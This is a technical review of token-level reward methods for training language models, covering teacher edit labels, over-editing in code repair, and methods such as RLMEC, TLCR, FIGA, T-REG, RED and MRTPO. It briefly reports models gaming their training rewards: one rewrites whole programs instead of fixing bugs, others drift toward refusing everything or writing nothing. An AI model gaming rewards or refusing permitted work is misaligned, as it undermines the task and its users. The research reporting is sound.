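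Many of the extra edits only add text, such as checks on the input, so they would produce more false positive labels than false negatives. Others may do harm that the tests miss. Among 530 repairs with a very large excess of edits, 35% changed what the function returned or how it affected other data. If such a change breaks something, the label marks a new error as good.

Asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 points. Cautious editing therefore didn't reduce accuracy here, although it did in grammar. This is likely because a failing test shows the model that something is wrong, while it has to notice a grammatical error on its own.

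Larger models and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce excess editing. Models of similar ability also differed widely. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting had more than four times the excess of Claude Opus 4.7. Ability at the task poorly predicts how much a model over-edits, just as it poorly predicts how well a model finds errors in mathematics.

### Training a more careful editor

If no available teacher edits sparingly enough, a developer can train one that does. Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of training a 4-billion-parameter model, then tested it on both familiar and new kinds of bug.

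| Training method | Successful repairs, familiar bugs | Successful repairs, new bugs | Excess edit, new bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on minimal repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 |
| Fine-tuning on its own smallest working repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 |
| Preference pairs, smaller repair preferred | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 |

A model fine-tuned on minimal repairs made tiny edits but failed on more than half of the new bugs. It had learned the planted bug patterns rather than how to repair code carefully. RLMEC's rewriter is also fine-tuned, so it may misjudge mistakes unlike those that Claude 2 corrected. Its training data is more varied than a fixed list of bugs, which may reduce this problem.

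Zhu and colleagues built preference pairs from two repairs that both worked, preferring the smaller one, whereas Xu and colleagues always preferred the revision to the original, however large the edit. One could combine the two approaches by asking the teacher for several revisions, discarding those that don't improve the answer, and pairing the original with the remaining revision that changes it least.

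In reinforcement learning, a working repair earned a reward of 0.1 minus the excess and a failed one earned −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 earned less than a failed one. Without such a penalty, training makes over-editing worse. When *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) rewarded a model only for correct repairs, the model learned to rewrite the program instead of locating the bug. As its accuracy improved, its edits grew until the edit cost exceeded 0.6.

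### Checking the labels before training

A developer can estimate how often a teacher changes good tokens by giving it answers known to be sound, with the usual prompt, and counting the changes. The developer can then estimate how often it catches bad tokens by planting errors in sound answers, as Zhu and colleagues did. If the teacher changes 3% of the tokens in sound answers and 70% of the planted errors, and about 4% of the policy's tokens are wrong, the formula predicts that 49% of the negative labels will be correct. This is only an estimate because planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and a real error may lead the teacher to rewrite the text around it.

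Scoring each answer independently before and after editing shows whether the revisions are improvements. Guo and colleagues found a clear rise in the average reward score, but they used the same reward model that had selected the examples, and an average can rise even when many revisions are worse than the originals. It is better to use a scorer from another company, hide which text is the revision, and report the share of answers that got worse. Developers should also compare lengths, because a scorer biased toward long answers will score padded revisions higher.

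If a task has a verifiable result, the revised answer should reach it. This check catches failed corrections but not misplaced repairs, like the one that claims 14 + 3 = 11. A program that recalculates every sum in the revision would catch that error. The results in *EngTrace* suggest that such simple checks raise few false alarms.

The distribution of edit distances takes very little computation. The long tail matters more than the average, since those are the cases where the teacher has replaced most of an answer and the labels carry little information about any token. Developers can discard these cases or ask for another revision. They can also check whether the teacher edits every answer, however good, which would suggest that the prompt forces it to make changes.

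Negative labels are more accurate if a token gets one only when two teachers both change it. In the 200-token example, suppose each teacher changes 80% of the wrong tokens and 5% of the right ones, independently of the other. On average, both change 3.84 of the wrong tokens and 0.49 of the right ones, so 89% of the negative labels are correct instead of 33%, but only 64% of the errors get a label. The improvement will be smaller with real teachers because they share stylistic preferences, and two models from the same company are a poor choice. It works best to compare which tokens each teacher changed in the original answer, because two good revisions may fix the same fault with different words.

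Finally, people should audit a sample of the labels. Two hundred negative labels, each from a different answer, are enough to estimate a share of about one third with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. Annotators should see the original answer with the token marked, but not the revision, because seeing it would suggest that something was wrong.

Sampling neutral labels in the same way would waste effort. In the example, fewer than 1% of them are on wrong tokens that the teacher missed, so a sample of 200 would contain about one. To find what the teacher misses, annotators have to read whole answers and mark the errors before they see the edit. Fifty answers like the one in the example would contain about 300 wrong tokens to compare with the teacher's changes.

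## How much the token labels add

A teacher's edit provides a better answer, which any training method can learn from, and shows which tokens the teacher changed. Even accurate token labels may add little if the better answer accounts for most of the improvement. To separate the two effects, researchers have to train on the same edits with and without token rewards. The RLMEC paper, the TLCR paper and the paper by Xu and colleagues all include this comparison.

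### The same edits with and without token rewards

| Method and test | One score per answer, no edits | One score per answer, with edits | Token rewards, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, win rate against Davinci003 | 46.5% | 51.2% | 51.6% |
| RLMEC 13B, ECQA | 76.34% | 78.81% | 79.49% |
| RLMEC 13B, GSM8K | 53.45% | 58.38% | 58.15% |
| TLCR, MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 4.68 | 4.21 | 5.04 |

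In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the edits raise the win rate by 4.7 points and the token rewards add another 0.4. Each win rate has a margin of 1.8 points, which is the standard error for about 800 comparisons. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the effect of the token rewards is about −4.6 to 5.4 points, so they may have no effect or may help as much as the edits do. The interval for the edits is −0.3 to 9.7 points, so their effect is also uncertain. Measuring a true difference of 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 125,000 comparisons per policy.

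Chen and colleagues tested RLMEC's parts in more detail with three versions of the 13-billion-parameter policy. The first was trained only to imitate the rewriter's corrections, the second added reinforcement learning, and the third added token-level supervision. They don't specify what replaced the token rewards in the second version, but it was presumably one reward for the whole answer.

| Test | Starting model | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning | With token-level supervision |
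|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 76.12 | 77.85 | 78.81 | 79.49 |
| ARC-Easy | 62.46 | 64.18 | 64.52 | 65.19 |
| MMLU mathematics | 41.27 | 43.84 | 44.45 | 45.07 |
| GSM8K | 56.63 | 58.56 | 58.38 | 58.15 |

Imitating the corrections produced at least half of the gain on every test. Token-level supervision produced 16% to 25% of the gain on three of the tests and slightly lowered the score on the fourth, GSM8K. Across all four tests, the policy with token-level supervision answered about 34 more questions correctly, out of 6,863, than the policy without it. If the two policies' results differ on one question in ten, the standard error of that difference is about 26 questions, so chance could easily explain a gap of 34.

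Chen and colleagues see the GSM8K result as a sign that training without token-level supervision overfits. The training data included GSM8K problems but no MMLU questions. Of the three trained versions, the policy trained only to imitate did best on GSM8K and worst on MMLU. That pattern fits their explanation, but the difference on GSM8K is only about five problems.

### Why the edits lowered TLCR's baseline

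Yoon and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's text alone explained TLCR's gain. They paired each rejected response with GPT-4's revision of it and trained an ordinary reward model on these pairs. PPO with this reward model scored 4.21, compared with 4.68 when the reward model was trained on the original human preference pairs. With token rewards from the same edits, the score was 5.04.

The edits replaced different data in the two experiments. Xu and colleagues started from pairs of answers written by a small model, so Claude 2's edits could add knowledge that neither answer contained. In TLCR's dataset, people had already chosen the better response, and GPT-4 only edited the rejected one to be more like it. Training on the edited pairs therefore meant replacing the response people preferred with a partial imitation of it. If the preferred response took a different approach to the question,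 a minimal edit to the rejected one could not reproduce that advantage.

Nearly identical pairs may also be poor training data for a whole-answer reward model. The model learns to distinguish an answer from a slightly altered copy, but during PPO it has to rank answers that differ throughout. This problem was probably smaller for Xu and colleagues, because the edits shown in their paper add a lot of text.

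Some of the gap could be noise. If GPT-4's ratings of single answers have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, an average over 80 questions has a standard error of about 0.3. The drop from 4.68 to 4.21 is then roughly one standard error of the difference, and the rise from 4.21 to 5.04 is roughly two. Yoon and colleagues averaged three training runs, which reduces the error somewhat.

*TLCR* therefore offers fair evidence that a model learns more from these edits through token labels than through a single score. That alone doesn't show that token labels beat whole-answer training at its best, because whole-answer training works better on the original pairs than on the edited ones. TLCR's lead over ordinary PPO is 0.36, which includes any contribution from GPT-4's judgement. Yoon and colleagues already had the texts for a better control, which would have trained the whole-answer model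 on both kinds of pair, ranking the chosen response above the revision and the revision above the rejected response.

The evidence that the placement of labels matters is a little stronger for critiques. In CAPO's experiments, a language model's verdicts on individual steps helped, while its verdicts on whole answers made little difference.

### FIGA's re-tests

Two later papers used FIGA as a baseline and got disappointing results. Chen and colleagues used it to train policy models of two sizes on question answering, and both models got worse.

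| Policy | ECQA | QASC | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, starting model | 71.88 | 55.40 | 52.00 | 56.27 | 58.89 |
| 7B, after FIGA | 69.83 | 52.48 | 51.00 | 46.21 | 54.88 |
| 13B, starting model | 76.12 | 59.40 | 60.80 | 62.46 | 64.70 |
| 13B, after FIGA | 61.21 | 60.26 | 52.80 | 46.34 | 55.15 |

On MT-Bench, Yoon and colleagues measured 4.35 for FIGA, 3.90 for supervised fine-tuning, 4.33 for direct preference optimization (DPO) and 4.68 for PPO. So FIGA helped in this setting, about as much as DPO. Their AlpacaEval results show almost no gap between FIGA and PPO, since GPT-4 preferred TLCR to each of them in about 77% of cases.

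Poor tuning could explain the losses in question answering. FIGA is sensitive to its settings, and in the original experiments, penalising every removed token severely degraded the policy. Other baselines also did badly in Chen and colleagues' paper, where DPO lowered the smaller policy's mathematics score by more than 12 points. Chen and colleagues report one learning rate for all tasks and don't mention tuning each baseline separately. Unfamiliarity with FIGA is probably not the cause, because Wayne Xin Zhao and Ji-Rong Wen co-wrote both this paper and the original FIGA paper.

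The task may also matter. Guo and colleagues designed FIGA for open-ended answers, where a weak policy has much to gain from better content. The question-answering policies had less to gain because they had already trained on two of the four question sets. FIGA also has no term that keeps a policy near its starting point. ARC-Easy, on which the policies had not trained, accounts for almost two thirds of the smaller policy's drop in score. That looks like general damage to the policy, though the larger policy also lost 15 points on ECQA, which was in its training data.

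FIGA also depends on filtering its training data. Guo and colleagues trained only on prompts where the reference answer was far better than the policy's, and dropping that filter removed most of the gain. Neither re-test describes such a filter. In a human preference dataset, the chosen response is often only slightly better than the rejected one, so many edits would be matters of taste.

If the tuning caused the drop in the question-answering policies' scores, a search over FIGA's penalty threshold and learning rate should bring them back to at least their starting level. If the data caused it, filtering the data should help even at the old settings. Neither paper reports either test.

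### A reward model that learns to rewrite

Other researchers have tried to get token rewards without a stronger teacher. Zhou, Ji and colleagues, in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, train a rewriter on ordinary preference pairs. When this model receives a rejected response, it learns to write the chosen one. When it receives a chosen response, it learns to copy it unchanged. The loss for each pair is

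L = −log P(chosen | prompt, rejected) − log P(chosen | prompt, chosen).

To score a policy's answer, the program compares each token with the one the reward model predicts at that point. Every token before the first disagreement gets +1. From the first disagreement on, a token gets −1 if it differs from the prediction and 0 if it matches. Here is how this might work on the aspirin answer, with invented predictions.

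| Policy's token | Reward model's choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take | Take | +1 |
| two | one | −1 |
| aspirin | aspirin | 0 |
| every | every | 0 |
| hour | four | −1 |
| with | with | 0 |
| food | food | 0 |

RLMEC's rewriter works in a similar way, but it learned from Claude 2's corrections and is given a correct solution. Zhou, Ji and colleagues describe RLMEC's need for a teacher as its drawback. But a reward model trained on preference pairs instead of a teacher's corrections learns to replace whole answers, because the chosen and rejected responses usually differ throughout. Many of its disagreements with the policy will therefore be about wording rather than faults. Teaching it to copy chosen responses should limit this.

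The score also depends heavily on where the first disagreement occurs. A 200-token answer that first differs from the reward model's version at token 150 gets 149 points before its first penalty, while an answer with the same fault at token 2 gets only 1.

Zhou, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on safety, dialogue summaries and summaries of Reddit posts. They also ran a version that adds up the token rewards and gives PPO the sum as one score. Both versions use the same reward model, so only the placement of the reward differs. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each version to ordinary PPO.

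| Task and policy | Summed into one score | Token rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, 2B | 74.1% | 87.7% |
| Safety, 7B | 71.6% | 75.6% |
| Dialogue summaries, 2B | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| Dialogue summaries, 7B | 76.9% | 77.4% |
| Reddit summaries, 2B | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| Reddit summaries, 7B | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| Average | 73.5% | 76.9% |

Combining the token rewards into a single score preserves most of the advantage over PPO, so most of that advantage comes from the better reward model. On summaries, assigning rewards to individual tokens makes almost no difference. The paper's ± figures for these win rates don't help in judging the gaps between them, because nearly all the figures equal p(1 − p), the variance of a single comparison with win rate p.

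Placing rewards on individual tokens seems to matter more for safety. A policy can become safe by refusing everything, and ordinary PPO moved in that direction. Llama2-7B's score on a separate measure of helpfulness fell from −2.65 before training to −12.23 with PPO, −8.22 with the summed score and −4.03 with token rewards. The version with token rewards also won 81% of safety comparisons against the starting model, compared with 64% for the summed version. A single score for a harmful answer penalises everything in it, including the attempt to help, while token rewards can penalise the harmful parts without penalising the acceptable ones.

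When Zhou, Ji and colleagues removed the positive rewards, the 7-billion-parameter policy wrote nothing in 86% of cases. *TLCR* reports a milder form of this effect. With both positive and negative rewards, the average length of the dialogue summaries stayed within two tokens of the original, so padding does not explain the high win rates.

### Spreading an existing score over the answer

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use an ordinary reward model without any further training. They have it score the answer after each token, and each token's reward is the change it causes:

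r(t) = R(prompt, tokens up to t) − R(prompt, tokens up to t − 1).

The scores below are invented. They end at −1.2, the score of the aspirin answer in the earlier example.

| Token | Score so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 0.2 | |
| Take | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| two | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| aspirin | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| every | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| hour | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| with | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| food | −1.2 | 0 |

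The rewards add up to −1.4, the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every answer to that prompt, so subtracting it does not change the ranking of answers. This is potential-based shaping, with the score so far as the potential. With these rewards, unlike TLCR's, padding an answer raises the total only if it raises the reward model's final score.

That guarantee also limits what RED can achieve. RED may help PPO learn faster, but it adds no information about which answers are good. With a perfect value model, RED would be unnecessary when γ and λ are both 1, because the advantages would be the same without it. In practice, value models are imperfect, and the reward model may give a better early estimate.

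It is uncertain whether the reward model can meaningfully score an unfinished answer, such as "Take two aspirin every", because it was trained only on complete ones. A reward model could keep its scores near zero until the last token. RED would then give almost the whole reward to that token, as ordinary PPO does.

Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions, and report that their method got better reward scores and GPT-4 evaluations than PPO on all three. They also tested a method that divides the final score among tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each token, and it did worse than ordinary PPO. Both methods start from a reward model's score and use no teacher, so the contrast suggests that dividing the score poorly among tokens can be worse than leaving it all on the last one.

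### Contrasting a better and a worse rewrite

In *T-REG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that token rewards from AI annotators, used in methods such as FIGA, TLCR and RLMEC, contain errors, and that a policy trained directly on them inherits those errors. They propose keeping the preference between whole answers as the main objective and using token rewards only to guide how the policy distributes that preference across tokens.

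Their token rewards come from the starting policy itself. It receives the answer with a request to rewrite it so that it is more helpful, correct, coherent and concise, and again with a request to make it worse in those respects. The model doesn't write either version. A program feeds in the original answer where the rewrite would go and reads off each token's probability under both prompts. The reward is

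r = σ(log(p_better / p_worse)) − 0.5 = p_better / (p_better + p_worse) − 0.5.

If "hour" has a probability of 0.02 under the first prompt and 0.18 under the second, its reward is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. An unusual but harmless word with a probability of 0.05 under both prompts gets 0. RLMEC subtracts a fixed 0.5 from a single probability, so it would penalise that word in a wrong answer unless the rewriter had learned to copy it. Comparing two prompts cancels out style preferences that affect both equally.

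The method adds these rewards to DPO, which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In both responses, an extra term makes tokens with positive rewards more probable and tokens with negative rewards less probable. The term's weight is largest when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves.

The table shows results against GPT-4 models. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, and Arena-Hard contains 500 difficult requests.

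| Policy and benchmark | Starting model | DPO | DPO with T-REG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.0% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 22.3% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval 2 | 51.1% | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Arena-Hard | 40.8% | 58.6% | 60.2% |

Token rewards account for 15% and 24% of Llama's total gain and for 7% and 8% of Gemma's. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also added the same term to SimPO, a variant of DPO, which improved it by 1.0 to 1.3 points.

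The ablations with Llama suggest that the choice of tokens matters. Making every token of the chosen response more probable lowered DPO's Arena-Hard score from 35.9% to 32.7%, while the selective term raised it to 40.3%. The weighting also mattered, since giving the selective term a constant weight reduced the score to 35.1%, slightly below DPO without any token rewards.

The comparison with other token-level methods is less one-sided, and it shows that training directly on automatic token rewards can work. Reinforced token optimization (RTO) takes token rewards from a policy already trained with DPO and uses them in PPO. With Gemma, RTO scored 63.1% on Arena-Hard, ahead of T-REG's 60.2%, but it trailed T-REG on AlpacaEval 2.

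None of these experiments tests the objection to AI annotators. T-REG's rewards are also automatic labels, and they come from an 8- or 9-billion-parameter model, not a stronger teacher, so there is no reason to expect fewer errors in them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues make a better case for using such labels to supplement a more reliable signal. They could not measure the accuracy of their token rewards because they knew of no benchmark for this, and they show only three example tokens. One could test whether the edit labels from FIGA or TLCR work better as a supplement than T-REG's own labels.

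### Replaying an answer with the verifier's information

In many current tasks a program checks the answer, so the only difficulty is deciding which tokens should get the credit or blame. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization (MRTPO).

One task is to turn a question into a database query. The policy gets three separate rewards, for using the required format, writing a query that runs, and getting the right result. A method called GDPO converts each reward into an advantage separately, then gives every token the same sum of those advantages. If the policy writes the table name "telefone" where the database has "phone", the penalty also falls on the correct parts of the query.

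MRTPO feeds the policy's answer back to it with all the information the checks rely on: the format rules, the database's error message and a correct query. It then repeats this with one item left out, for instance the error message. At each token it measures how much the omission changes the model's prediction. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance q, which is 0 if the two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The token's share of that reward's advantage is

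w = (1 − β) + β × q / (average q over the answer).

Suppose a four-token answer has distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Their average is 0.25, and at β = 0.5 the weights are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.9. An advantage of −1 becomes −0.7 for the first three tokens and −1.9 for the last. The weights always average 1, so before a final rescaling, the weighting does not change the answer's total advantage.

In RLMEC, the rewriter's probabilities determine how large each reward is. In MRTPO, the program that checks the answer sets the size of the reward, and the replay only changes where the credit goes. A bad replay can put a penalty in the wrong place, but it can't cause a correct query to be scored as incorrect.

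However, the distance measures only how much the prediction changes, not whether the token becomes more or less likely, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean the token is wrong. Suppose the policy guesses the right column with a probability of 0.3, and seeing the correct query would have raised that to 0.95. If the policy's query fails because of another mistake, this correct token gets an extra share of the penalty because the prediction changes so much. RLMEC's formula would give the token 0, because its probability with the solution in view is high.

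The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Queries, 3B | Queries, 7B | Instructions, 4B | Instructions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.88 | 69.28 | 58.26 | 50.15 |
| GRPO | 65.37 | 70.93 | 61.12 | 56.54 |
| GDPO | 67.32 | 71.55 | 61.37 | 56.67 |
| Self-distillation | 59.02 | 71.49 | | |
| MRTPO | 68.60 | 73.15 | 62.54 | 57.36 |

MRTPO leads GDPO by 0.7 to 1.6 points. The most reliable result is for queries with the 7-billion-parameter model, where the lead is 1.6 points and scores varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between training runs. With the smaller query model, GDPO's scores varied by 1.7 points, more than MRTPO's lead. In instruction following, the largest gains came on IFBench, whose constraints did not appear in training. The share of fully correct answers on IFBench rose from 36.4% to 38.8% with one model and from 35.7% to 38.9% with the other.

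### Models that score their own tokens after seeing the answer

Self-distillation uses similar information to give the student a target to imitate. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the teacher is the same model with the solution in view. Other versions show the teacher feedback from the environment, such as an error message, instead of a solution. In one common form of the objective, the push on a token the student wrote is proportional to

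log p(token, with the answer) − log p(token, without it).

RLMEC uses only the first of these probabilities and compares it with 0.5. The table applies both formulas to a wrong answer with invented probabilities.

| Token | With the answer | Without it | RLMEC's reward | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.02 | 0.60 | −0.1 | −3.4 |
| Sound but unusual | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.1 | 0 |
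| Sound and rare for this policy | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.8 |

Self-distillation leaves unusual wording alone because the student's own probability is the baseline. RLMEC relies on its rewriter's training, which should teach it to copy sound text and so give the unusual token a probability much higher than 0.30. Self-distillation can also reward good tokens in a wrong answer, which RLMEC never does. But it has no limit like RLMEC's −0.1, so a teacher's error on a token can do more damage.

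In the query experiments by Zhai and colleagues, self-distillation raised the 3-billion-parameter model from 53.88% to only 59.02%, while GDPO reached 67.32%. With the larger model, the two methods scored equally. MRTPO beat self-distillation at both sizes, although both use the correct query. So on this task, a model's view of the answer was more useful for deciding where to assign reward than as a target to imitate. Only one paper makes this comparison, and its main purpose is to present MRTPO.

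### Where edit labels stand in 2026

All four papers on edit labels use policies from 2023 (Alpaca-7B, LLaMA, Llama 2 and MAmmoTH), as do the re-tests of FIGA. Critique methods have since been applied to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but labels from a teacher's edits appear to be untested on any model from 2025 or 2026. Current policies are much stronger and make fewer obvious mistakes, so the earlier gains don't reliably predict how much such labels would help today.

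Research has shifted towards signals that need no rewritten answer. Zhai and colleagues' review of ways to assign credit to tokens lists reward models for reasoning steps, value estimates from sampled continuations, the policy's uncertainty at each token, and replays with part of the prompt removed. None of these methods uses edits. The method on their list most similar to TLCR is a classifier that grades tokens separately for each item of a scoring rubric.

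One likely reason is that a teacher has to write nearly the whole answer again to edit it, which takes a lot of computation for the long mathematical solutions that Zhang's April 2026 survey of credit assignment describes. T-REG needs two passes over a finished answer, and MRTPO needs one for each reward plus one more. Each pass is much faster than writing the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

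A teacher's opinion is also less necessary on verifiable tasks, because a program can check the answer. Edit labels are more useful for advice, explanations and other open-ended writing, where no such program exists. But two teacher-free alternatives, T-REG and the rewriting reward model, were also tested on open-ended tasks, and neither has been compared with labels from a strong teacher's edits.
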